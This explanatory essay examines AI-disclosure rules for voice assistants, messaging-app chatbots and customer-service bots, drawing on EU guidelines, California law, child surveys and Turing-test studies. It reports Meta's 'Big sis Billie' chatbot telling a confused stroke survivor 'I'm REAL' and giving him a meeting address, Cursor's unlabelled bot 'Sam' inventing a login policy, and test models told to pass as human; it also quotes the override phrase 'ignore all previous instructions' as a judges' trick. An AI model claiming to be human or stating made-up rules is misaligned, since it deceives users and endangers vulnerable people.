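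The association writes that a website chatbot with a label such as "[company name] bot" is often obviously an AI, but that this changes if, for example, minors are part of the audience. Children often talk to Siri and Alexa, so by the association's reasoning, the exception for obvious AI might not cover these assistants.

### RTR's example after the July guidelines

RTR's page still contained the example on 2 August 2026, the day the rule began to apply and 13 days after the European Commission approved the content of its guidelines. The example may be old text that nobody has revised. Earlier slides by RTR employee Thomas Schreiber also contain it, as do slides from the Münchner Datenschutz-Tag (2025), a data protection conference in Munich.

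Schreiber used different examples in *Fit & proper AI* (Schreiber and Steyer, 2026), a presentation on 2 July about the draft guidelines. It lists voice assistants among the systems that the rule covers. Its examples of obvious AI are coding tools for developers and opponents in computer games, with a reminder to consider the target group. This doesn't prove that RTR had changed its mind about Siri, because the relevant slide summarises the Commission's draft.

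In its final guidelines, the European Commission also lists voice assistants among the systems covered by Article 50(1). This is consistent with RTR's example, because a system only needs an exception if the rule covers it. The same list includes coding agents, for instance, but the Commission exempts coding chatbots that are available only to professional developers.

The sentence about vulnerable users is a bigger problem for RTR's example. On the strict reading, the example fails because anyone in the room can talk to a kitchen speaker, including young children. On the looser reading, it fails only if children, older people or other vulnerable users are less likely to realise that they are talking to an AI. On this reading, the example could still hold for an assistant that has a flat voice and responds only to its wake word. It would be harder to defend for one that sounds human, because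 the Commission wants almost no doubt left and treats a human-sounding voice as a reason for doubt.

The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) had asked the Commission for categories of products that are normally obvious as AI. The Commission gave examples, but none is a phone assistant or a smart speaker. The association's second response, *Zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission in Bezug auf einen Entwurf für Leitlinien* (June 2026), called the draft helpful and pointed out that the examples of game characters and realistic virtual-reality avatars overlapped, but it didn't mention Siri or Alexa again.

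RTR's opinion may matter little. Its page is advice, and the Commission's AI Office would probably supervise the new Siri because Siri runs on models that Apple presents as its own.

### Smart speakers and ovens

The European Commission's exemption for home appliances covers an oven that responds to commands such as "220 degrees for forty minutes", because its AI only helps people operate the oven. The exemption doesn't cover Alexa, which also answers general questions and tells stories. If the manufacturer built Alexa into the oven, the exemption would no longer cover everything the oven could do.

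The exemption depends on what the AI can do, so it wouldn't be enough for Amazon to reply that people mostly use a smart speaker like an appliance. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) asked Scottish schoolchildren what they did with their smart speakers. Playing music made up 40% of the selections, compared with 20% for asking questions and 12% for jokes. But a child who asks for a song can also ask the same speaker a question about heaven.

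Many smart speakers, unlike ovens, carry phone calls and messages from other rooms. It is therefore normal to hear a person's voice from a speaker, and a small child can't always tell whether a voice is a person's or the machine's.

### What children believe about Alexa

Andries and Robertson surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two primary schools in central Scotland in autumn 2022. They also interviewed 28 children, some as young as six, in ten small groups. In the survey, 82% classified technology like Alexa as artificial intelligence, 15% as an object, and 1% each as a human, an animal or something else.

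So only one or two of the 166 children thought Alexa was human. The 15% who called it an object didn't think it was human either, though some of them might not have known it was an AI. The same children were much less certain about what Alexa could do or feel. The table gives their answers in percent.

| Question about smart speakers | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feelings? | 28 | 37 | 35 |
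| Can it feel offended? | 23 | 50 | 27 |
| Does it have friends? | 22 | 42 | 36 |
| Can it think for itself? | 29 | 39 | 32 |
| Is it smart? | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Does it always give correct information? | 35 | 44 | 21 |

A child can believe both that Alexa is an AI and that shouting at it hurts its feelings. Some of the children interviewed thought Alexa went quiet after being shouted at because it was sulking. One girl suggested putting a gravestone in the garden if her speaker broke. An AI notice wouldn't correct any of this, since most of these children already called Alexa an AI.

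Some other answers cast doubt on the 82%. A few children thought it safer to treat the speaker as if it had feelings, in case there was "someone inside". In the interviews, children generally thought that speakers followed people's instructions or that people controlled them directly. A child who thinks an employee operates Alexa from an office could still tick "artificial intelligence" on a questionnaire.

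Kindness towards a device is weaker evidence of confusion. Andries and Robertson describe a study by Flanagan and colleagues (2023) in which all 127 children, aged 4 to 11, thought it wrong to harm Alexa, a small humanoid robot or a Roomba vacuum cleaner, though presumably none of them thought the Roomba was a person.

In a German study of 27 children aged 6 to 10, Festerling and Siraj (2020) found that the children saw Alexa's constant readiness to answer as unlike a human. The children thought people have a right to stay silent or ignore someone. This readiness is a useful clue that an assistant isn't human, because even one with a human-sounding voice still answers at any hour without complaining.

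On the looser reading, the Scottish figures support RTR's example, at least for children who grew up with Alexa. But 92% of those surveyed had a smart speaker at home, and neither school was in a poor area. A child who first uses Alexa at a friend's house may know less.

The figures also can't be applied to older adults, the other large group that the Commission worries about. An eighty-year-old learned over several decades that a voice on the phone belonged to a person, unlike an eight-year-old who may have heard Alexa before learning to talk. Apple and Amazon would need to test older first-time users separately.

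### New products under the old names

Siri dates from 2011. For most of its history it answered commands with short, mostly prepared replies in a synthetic voice, and few people could have held a long conversation with it. Alexa worked similarly. Amazon announced Alexa+, a version based on large language models, in February 2025.

On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced "Siri AI", a replacement for Siri that can hold a back-and-forth conversation and draw on the user's messages, emails and photos (Apple, 2026). A new app saves conversations and syncs them across devices. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* (2026) reports that Apple developed Siri AI with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Apple released its main software updates on 14 September and extended Siri AI to more languages on 26 October.

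On newer devices with enough memory, people can also adjust how expressive Siri sounds and how quickly it speaks. When Apple announced this feature, the only iPhones that offered it were the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max. According to TechCabal, the iPhone 11 through the standard iPhone 15 get the new operating system without Siri AI.

In the EU, the name Siri covers different products even within one household. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple said it planned to offer Siri AI there on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and gave no date for the other devices. Under that plan, a woman in Vienna could ask the old Siri for the weather on her phone and then discuss her divorce with the new one on her Mac, but RTR doesn't distinguish between the two in its example.

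The old reputation still helps users recognize that they are talking to an AI. Someone who learned in 2015 that Siri is a machine is still right, however well the new model speaks. If she says "Hey Siri" and a warm, natural voice answers, she will probably conclude that Siri has improved rather than that a person is answering.

Her knowledge of Siri's abilities is out of date. She may trust an answer that Siri made up because she assumes it still picks from prepared ones, or she may not realize that it can read her emails. These are good reasons for Apple to explain the new product, but it is still just as obvious that Siri is an AI.

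Siri's reputation is less useful to people who recognised the assistant mainly by its voice. Suppose a user's father is in the next room and hears her having a lively conversation about train times. He would have recognised the old voice at once, but with the new one he might think she had a visitor. Siri's name would help him only if he had heard her say it.

Apple's new name, "Siri AI", could solve part of this problem. "Hello, I am Siri AI" would be a much better greeting than the one the German lawyers rejected, because it identifies the assistant as AI. But users still say "Hey Siri", and Apple often drops the "AI" in its own announcement, so people who only use the assistant by voice may never hear the new name. The name "Alexa+" doesn't indicate that the assistant is AI.

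### Giving the notice by voice

A spoken notice can be a nuisance. If someone asks for a nine-minute pasta timer, "This is an AI-powered assistant" takes longer to say than the answer, so it would be silly to repeat it before every timer. For longer voice conversations, the European Commission suggests reminders where appropriate, particularly after interruptions or if the AI changes roles.

It would be sensible for Siri and Alexa to say in one sentence during set-up that they are AI, repeat this when the device recognises a new voice, and answer honestly whenever someone asks. An on-screen label would help people who can see it, but not blind users or anyone talking to a speaker without a screen. The chime before Siri listens wouldn't be enough, because a sound alone doesn't count as a notice.

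### California's exclusion for voice devices

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, excludes a stand-alone consumer device that functions as a speaker and voice command interface and acts as a voice-activated assistant. The exclusion applies only if the device neither sustains a relationship across multiple interactions nor generates outputs likely to elicit emotional responses in the user.

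An older Echo speaker that plays music and sets timers should qualify. Siri on an iPhone probably doesn't, because a phone is much more than a speaker and voice command interface. Apple could still argue that Siri isn't a companion chatbot, but that argument is harder to make now that Siri can hold a conversation that users can return to the next day.

The same improvements could disqualify a speaker from the exclusion. An assistant that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it on Monday is arguably sustaining a relationship, even if its hardware hasn't changed. Makers often update speakers over the internet, so a device could qualify for the exclusion when a family buys it and stop qualifying after an update.

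The condition about emotional responses is hard to apply. Read literally, it could exempt almost no smart speaker from the law, since jokes are supposed to make people laugh and sad songs may make them cry. Legislators more likely meant attachment and distress. Even then, the 2022 version of Alexa might not have met the condition, since some of the Scottish children thought it sang "Happy Birthday" because it was happy.

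Without the exclusion, Amazon would still rarely have to give adults an AI notice, because someone who says "Alexa" to an Echo speaker they bought is unlikely to think a person is answering. Losing it would matter more for children, because if the speaker counts as a companion chatbot, Amazon must give the notice, and reminders every three hours, to any user it knows is a minor.

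## Meta AI and other chatbots inside messaging apps

Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, has a more informative name than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because it contains "AI". But people open those apps to message other people, and many never asked for an assistant there. Meta has also offered AI characters with human names and faces, and one of them convinced a confused 76-year-old man that a young woman was waiting for him in New York. ChatGPT on WhatsApp is an intermediate case, because many users know the brand but encounter it in another company's app.

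### An assistant among friends

Every conversation in ChatGPT's own app is with the AI, so users only have to learn this once. A messaging app lists conversations with people and with AIs in the same format, usually a name, a small picture and the latest message, so users have to look at each one to know whether it involves an AI.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that putting chatbots among direct messages makes them seem more human, because people have learned to treat that part of an app as personal (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*). This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits how people use these apps.

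Users of Meta AI also may not have chosen it. In the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*, WhatsApp calls the assistant "entirely optional" and compares it to other permanent features, such as channels. People don't have to use the assistant, but they can't remove it. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says Meta automatically includes it in the search, messaging and feeds of its apps, though not in Messenger Kids. So installing WhatsApp, unlike installing ChatGPT, is not evidence that someone expected to talk to an AI.

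Some people may start using Meta AI by accident. The search bar at the top of WhatsApp is labeled "Ask Meta AI or Search", so a woman looking for a message with her brother's new address could type a question there and get an answer from the assistant.

### How Meta marks its assistant

In WhatsApp, the BBC found Meta AI's logo, a blue circle with pink and green splashes, in the bottom right corner of the chat list. In Messenger, a box for writing to Meta AI sits at the very top, above the user's friends and family, according to Popular Science's *Where to find Meta AI in Facebook, WhatsApp, and Instagram*. The ring-shaped logo helps a little, since few people use one as their profile picture, but the name "Meta AI" is much clearer because only people who have learned what the logo stands for can tell that it marks an AI.

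WhatsApp also displays a message explaining what Meta AI is before the user asks a first question. This timing meets the EU rule, and if the message plainly identifies the assistant as an AI, Meta has given the required notice and doesn't need the obviousness exception. That exception might not apply anyway, because the European Commission lists chatbots in online platforms among the systems that need a notice. The message is long, though, and people who want a quick answer tend to tap past long messages.

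The explanation may not reach everyone in a group chat. Instagram lets a user type "@", select Meta AI and ask a question in an existing conversation, where the others see both the question and the reply. WhatsApp advertises the same feature. If one member of a five-person group asks a question, the other four see an AI's message among their friends' messages, and some of them may never have opened Meta AI themselves. They can still see the name above the reply, so Meta has a good reason not to give its assistant a human name.

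WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out Meta AI tab to centralize AI-powered tools* describes a version for some iPhone testers in which Meta AI has its own tab. Tapping it opens a screen for AI tools, much as opening ChatGPT would. But the tab is an additional way to reach the assistant, so it wouldn't help people who reach it through a group.

Snapchat's My AI had a similar position before Meta AI did. When Snap opened My AI to all users in April 2023, it pinned the chatbot above their friends in the chat list, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it. Its name also contains "AI", but users can rename it and dress its cartoon avatar, and their friends have cartoon avatars too. A user who renames it "Max" still knows that Max is a chatbot, but a younger sibling who picks up the phone may not.

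In August 2023, My AI posted a one-second video that some users thought showed a wall and a ceiling, and then stopped answering. Snap blamed a technical fault. The video understandably alarmed some users, since a chatbot has no physical surroundings to film. Even a chatbot with "AI" in its name can make people wonder whether a person is behind it if it does something they associate with someone holding a phone.

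### Big sis Billie

In the autumn of 2023, Meta introduced 28 AI characters, many with celebrities' faces. It gave them profiles on Facebook and Instagram, through which American testers could message them (Meta, 2023). Users could tell from a name like "Alvin the Alien" that the character was invented, but "Amber" and "Angie" could be the names of real people. AI-generated pictures in the characters' posts had a watermark and the hashtag "#ImaginedWithAI".

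One character, Billie, looked like the model Kendall Jenner, and Meta promoted it as an older sister who gave advice. Meta deleted the characters' profiles within a year, but kept a version of Billie in Messenger under the name "Big sis Billie", with a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, came across this version in early 2025. He had had a stroke in 2017 and never recovered the concentration needed for kitchen work. More recently he had got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, which had a three-month wait. Facebook was his main social outlet outside the family.

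Horwitz describes the chat from a transcript the family provided. It began when Wongbandue sent the letter "T", apparently by mistake. The chatbot's replies were flirtatious from then on, though he at first addressed Billie as his sister. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot proposed that they meet, and when he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

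On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase and hurried off in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It said the character was not Jenner and did not claim to be, but the family had not complained that it impersonated Jenner.

### The label and the conversation

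The chat did have an AI notice at the top: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The first sentence is plainer than the error warnings that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have displayed in their own apps, but Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen.

The abbreviation "AI" remained under Billie's name, in smaller type. Next to the profile picture was a blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, meaning that the account belongs to whoever it claims to. Someone wondering whether a woman is real could easily take the tick to mean that she is.

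When Wongbandue asked whether the chatbot was real, the screen showed a small "AI" label, but the name, the picture and the chatbot's answer all suggested he was talking to a person. The answer probably mattered most, because it responded directly to his doubt. His daughter, Julie, told Reuters that he would probably have stopped believing someone was waiting for him in New York if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real.

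That is plausible but impossible to check. His wife, his daughter and the police all failed to keep him at home that day, but none of them could tell him that Billie was an AI, because the family only found the messages the day after his fall. Linda thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. A conspicuous label in the list of chats can therefore also help relatives, who may be better able to understand it.

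The EU rule did not yet apply and would not have covered a user in New Jersey anyway. If it had, the opening text might have been adequate notice for most adults, but the chatbot's answer would still have been a problem. The European Commission's July guidelines require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI to a user who asks or seems confused, and Wongbandue did both.

Under California's test, Meta could argue that a reasonable person who had read the opening text would treat "I'm REAL" as part of a game. That argument might well succeed, since many adults enjoy role play with a character they know is artificial. A reasonable person test may therefore do little for someone with dementia or the effects of a stroke. Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what a reasonable person would believe.

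### What changed after the report

Meta's rules placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real or proposing to meet users, according to an internal policy document of more than 200 pages that Horwitz obtained. The document also allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that part after Reuters asked about it, but kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter, and Meta's characters were still assuring users that they were real.

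The Decoder reported that Senator Josh Hawley called for an investigation. In October 2025, he helped introduce the federal GUARD Act. New York legislators had already passed a law on AI companions when the article appeared, and it took effect in November. The New York law would require a notice at the start of a chat like Wongbandue's, but the reminder it requires every three hours might never have appeared, because the whole transcript is about a thousand words long.

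The case was still part of the debate in July 2026, when letters to chatbot companies about ageing, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), cited the article alongside research on how generative AI could help people with cognitive disabilities. Some of the people a chatbot could help most may also be among those it could most easily mislead.

Instagram replaced its "AI creator" label with "AI-generated profile" on 31 August 2026 and announced restrictions on profiles that don't follow the rule, according to Android Central's *Is it AI?*. The old label was ambiguous because an "AI creator" could be a human artist who uses AI. The new label applies to profiles of AI-made people, not chatbots, but a label in a chat window could be ambiguous in the same way. "AI" beside a name could mean that a person works in AI or uses it to write. A label such as "AI character, not a person" would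 be hard to misread.

### Whether people notice the badge

There is very little direct evidence on whether people notice AI badges in chats. The most detailed comes from three members of the Wongbandue family. Wongbandue himself either missed the letters "AI" or did not believe them. When Linda and Julie opened Messenger on his phone, Julie immediately said, "Mom, it's an AI," and Linda replied, "It's a what?"

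Julie may have read the small letters or recognised the kind of character from elsewhere. Linda's reply could mean that she was shocked or that she didn't know what "an AI" was. If she didn't know, a larger badge would not have helped her, but the words "computer program" might have.

Meta could test fairly cheaply whether users can tell that a chat is with an AI. It could show people of different ages a list of ten chats, one of them with an AI character, and ask which are not with a person. Different groups would see the AI disclosed in small letters, a larger label or a full sentence, with and without the blue tick. The test would also show whether the tick cancels out the label's effect, which is unclear from the existing evidence. It would need to include people with mild cognitive impairment, because results from healthy adults would be weak evidence of how a man in Wongbandue's condition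 would respond.

### ChatGPT on WhatsApp

OpenAI brought ChatGPT to WhatsApp in December 2024. To start a chat, users saved a phone number, checked that the contact had WhatsApp's verified badge and sent a message such as "Hello", according to Gizbot's *Now you can call ChatGPT or message it directly on WhatsApp*. OpenAI reported in *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there by October 2025.

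That month Meta announced that it would no longer let AI companies offer general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's tools for businesses. The terms took effect on 15 January 2026, and ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity had to leave. Businesses could still use AI for supporting functions such as customer service, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025) notes. The ban wasn't meant to address AI notices, but it removed chatbots that many people would recognise as AI and left those that answer under a shop's name, which need a notice more.

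The European Commission treated the ban as a competition problem. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes how Meta readmitted its rivals in March for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban in practice. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the decision rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026).

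ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July (The Decoder, *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*, 2026), but only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI's undated help page, *1-800-ChatGPT*, also describes the service as available there again. Access depends on the country code of the user's WhatsApp number, so someone with an Austrian number should be able to use it while visiting the United States.

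Users don't need a ChatGPT account. They write to a contact called "1-800-CHATGPT", which contains the brand name but looks like an American helpline number, and helplines are often answered by people. Someone who saved the number after reading about ChatGPT will not be misled, but a father might be if his daughter saves it on his phone and tells him to write there about his tomatoes. If she saves it as "Garden help", WhatsApp will show him that name instead of OpenAI's.

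### Which signals carry over

The table compares the signals that adult users normally get.

| Signal | ChatGPT in its own app | ChatGPT on WhatsApp | Meta AI | Big sis Billie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name points to AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| The user chose to contact an AI | Usually | Usually | Often not | Apparently not |
| The screen is only for AI chats | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
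| Marks that stay in view | Product name | Contact name, verified badge | Name, logo | Name, blue tick, small "AI" |

A chatbot's name carries over best to a messaging app, as long as nobody changes it. The verified badge also carries over. On ChatGPT's contact, it confirms that the account belongs to OpenAI, which protects users from impostors, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program writes the replies.

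The first message can identify the AI as clearly in WhatsApp as anywhere else, but it soon scrolls out of view. People regularly start new conversations in ChatGPT's own app, which can show a notice again each time, whereas a WhatsApp chat is usually one thread that goes on for months. The European Commission advises giving the information at the start of each "interactive session", which is hard to apply to such a thread unless a long pause counts as the end of a session.

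In WhatsApp, the user also usually writes first. If the AI notice is in ChatGPT's reply, the user sees it only after sending a message, which matters more if that message describes a rash than if it just says "Hello". A notice in the contact's name, such as "ChatGPT (AI)", would be visible before the user writes and would stay in view. OpenAI can choose how it presents its account but can't redesign WhatsApp's screen, so the name is the best place for the notice.

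People who use ChatGPT on WhatsApp have mostly chosen to, since they have to save the number or follow a link, but people who use Meta AI there often haven't, because Meta put it in the app. Neither chatbot has a dedicated screen. OpenAI therefore has a weaker argument for the obviousness exception on WhatsApp than in its own app, though still a reasonable one for people who added the contact themselves. Meta AI has the clearer name, but Meta can't rely on its users having looked for an AI.

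Smaller assistants have a weaker case than either for not telling users they are AI. The Brussels Times mentions Luzia and Poke among the services that people used in WhatsApp before the ban, and the Commission's order lets such services return. Luzia is a woman's name, so users could mistake it for a personal contact in a list of chats.

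## Cursor's "Sam" and customer service without an AI label

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, emailed its support address and got answers from "Sam". The company hadn't told them that Sam was an AI. One answer contained a rule the company had never made, and customers believed it. Most of these customers were programmers who worked with language models every day, but they still didn't realize an AI was answering their emails.

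### What happened at Cursor

Programmers often use several computers, so they were annoyed when Cursor started logging them out each time they switched. One asked support about it. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email, which described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

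No such policy existed. The customer described the problem on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and readers took Sam's explanation as an official statement from the company. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* reproduces the opening of a New York Times article, which says the bot had alerted "several customers" to the supposed change.

As the news spread, some customers complained that the company had not been open about using AI. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, then replied on Reddit that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised for the confusion and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

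Truell confirmed in his post that Sam was an AI and that its answer was wrong. The evidence about cancellations is weaker. Goldman mentions reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, eWeek writes that some threatened to, and neither gives a number. Anysphere did not respond to Goldman's request for comment, and the Reddit post that quoted Sam's email has since disappeared.

Anysphere began labelling its AI replies after the incident. Customers describe emails from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant" in *How to get a human reply*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum. This name should meet the European Commission's standard for an AI notice.

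### What a label would have changed

Sam's email misled customers about the login policy and about who had written to them. An AI notice would have corrected only the second mistake. A customer who knew Sam was an AI might still have believed the policy, since it's reasonable to expect a company's support bot to state its rules correctly. But the notice would have given that customer a reason to check with a human before cancelling, and given people who read about the email on Reddit a reason to doubt it.

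Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, made both points in a post that Goldman quotes. Kozyrkov wrote that companies have to expect AI to make mistakes and remain responsible for them, and that users also "hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human". Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the other.

Email has the same timing problem as ChatGPT on WhatsApp, because the customer writes before seeing any label in the reply. A company can avoid this by putting the notice beside the support address on its website and repeating it in the reply for people who found the address elsewhere.

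The EU's average person test allows a provider to assume more knowledge if only professionals have access to a system. Cursor's customers would be among the most knowledgeable users. They knew that language models could write a polite support email, and many had probably used Cursor to build similar tools, but they didn't know whether Anysphere had an employee called Sam. The European Commission told the trade association ACT that general awareness of chatbots doesn't mean people recognise one when they meet it. Sam's case shows that this is true even of experts.

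The same programmer can easily tell that an AI writes the suggested code inside Cursor. But a company known for its AI product may still employ people to answer its email, so the programmer can't assume that an AI wrote a support reply.

Some customers became suspicious. Melanie Warrick, cofounder of a healthcare AI start-up, told Goldman about getting the same canned, "likely AI-generated" response several times while trying to fix an error. The repetition suggested an AI, but Warrick couldn't be sure, because human support staff also paste prepared answers.

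In later posts on Cursor's forum, customers instead complain about support they know or believe to be AI. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, customers call Sam the "AI Bot", and one complains that he heard nothing after Sam promised to connect him with a human. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a customer in a billing dispute lists emails from "Sam AI" and "Billing Jessica" and asks for a "human discussion". Another accuses a forum employee of posting a reply that was "100% AI".

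These are angry customers' claims, and nobody has checked them. But such suspicion is a predictable result of presenting an AI as a person. Labels on AI emails are useful only if customers believe that unlabelled ones come from people, and some of Cursor's customers evidently no longer did.

### Whether the text could have given Sam away

The best evidence on whether people can recognise an AI from its writing comes from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, then decides which is the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of this test with current language models. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a later journal article, includes those results and adds a longer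 test.

They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with the human and the AI at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. Games had a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. The software delayed the AI's messages slightly so that instant answers wouldn't give it away.

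Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the judge that it was human. They told some models to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so it was a strong one. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent.

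The table shows the percentage of games in which judges picked the AI as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

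When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Judges were always choosing between two partners, so the 73% doesn't show how many people would think GPT-4.5 was a person if they met it on its own. Without the persona it did much worse, and its results were not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group. A model's ability to pass as human therefore depends heavily on its instructions.

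Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. This fits what happened at Cursor, although the test did not compare professional programmers with other people.

### Later tests

Five minutes is not long, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new people and a fixed limit of fifteen minutes. Conversations had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped judges against ELIZA but didn't let them reliably spot the modern models.

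The result also seems to hold in a language with much less training data than English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to beat ChatGPT 5.2, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written standard. The model wrote its own persona prompt from a description of the experiment. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes each, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be somewhat better than chance, but they clearly weren't good at the task.

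The Finnish judges went wrong most often when they relied on language. When they took slang, a missing comma or a casual word ending as a sign of a person, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings or tested known weaknesses of language models.

Other tests have been easier for the judges. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a human or an AI, then guessed which it was. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of those against an AI. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions, where people sometimes mistook a model for a human.

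AI was easier to recognize by voice than in text, at least early in 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. A caller to a telephone helpline may therefore have had a better chance of recognizing an AI than someone who got an email from Sam, though voice models have probably improved since.

### Why customers are easier to mislead than judges

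The judges in Jones and Bergen's test knew that one partner was human and the other an AI, as Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Their task was to identify the AI, whereas Cursor's customers were contacting support to find out why they kept getting logged out.

People's starting assumptions should strongly affect how they interpret the same reply. Suppose an AI is three times as likely as an employee to write a stiff, flawless reply. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be answering should, after reading such a reply, put the chance that it came from an AI at 75%. A customer who assumed that only one support email in ten comes from an AI should put it at 25%. She will still believe an employee wrote it, which is reasonable given what she knows.

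Judges can also ask whatever they like. In Jones and Bergen's test, they most often made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. They did best when they typed nonsense or used tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few customers would do this when asking for a refund, since a human employee would find it odd.

In 19% of games, judges asked whether their partner was human, and the models had instructions to deceive them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a support bot is supposed to answer that question truthfully, and some AI developers require the same of businesses that use their models. These rules don't help customers who have no doubt that Sam is a person, because they won't ask.

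Customers also make a different comparison. The judge sees the AI beside a real person, often a student who makes typos and jokes, while a customer sees only one reply and compares it with memories of other support emails. Those emails tend to be polite, correct and rather bland, so people expect a company to write in the formal style that may have given away GPT-4.5 without its persona. A support bot may therefore need only a first name and a polite tone rather than an elaborate character.

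Customers' suspicion that they are talking to a bot doesn't make AI status obvious in the legal sense, because they are still guessing. Many have met bad chatbots and now suspect one whenever they open a help window. They might spot an unlabelled AI fairly easily, since a bot that keeps missing the point will confirm their suspicion. But suspicion also makes people doubt human employees, as at Cursor.

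### The commercial reason to stay silent

A well-known field experiment suggests that a company can lose most of its sales by disclosing its use of AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from skilled workers, inexperienced workers or a chatbot. The chatbot either didn't disclose that it was a machine or did so at different points in the call.

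When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as the skilled workers and about four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

That result predates ChatGPT, when few people had spoken to a machine that could hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with more experience of AI. Many more people have that experience now, so the effect may well be smaller, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the effect, but the EU rule doesn't allow companies to wait.

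Sales calls also differ from customer service. Someone who gets an unwanted call can hang up as soon as a machine introduces itself, but a customer who wants a refund has to deal with whoever answers. The shop might lose some goodwill by labelling its bot, though probably not four-fifths of its refund requests. (It might not even mind losing a few of those.)

A service company still has a reason to hesitate before disclosing that its support agent is an AI. Sanketh Balakrishna, an engineering manager at the software company Datadog, told Goldman that knowing the only support available was an error-prone AI "could undermine confidence". A customer who learns this before buying might choose a competitor. But silence is riskier for Cursor than for the company in the 2019 experiment, because a subscriber deals with the company for months and has many chances to find out, while someone who receives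 a single sales call may never do so.

*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) asked people to imagine getting help from a representative that they knew was an AI. In one version, it made small talk about the flu season before turning to their order. People found this exchange awkward and were less satisfied. The study had no group that believed the representative was human, so it can't show whether disclosure itself lowers satisfaction. But it suggests that a company that labels its bot should also stop having it make small talk.

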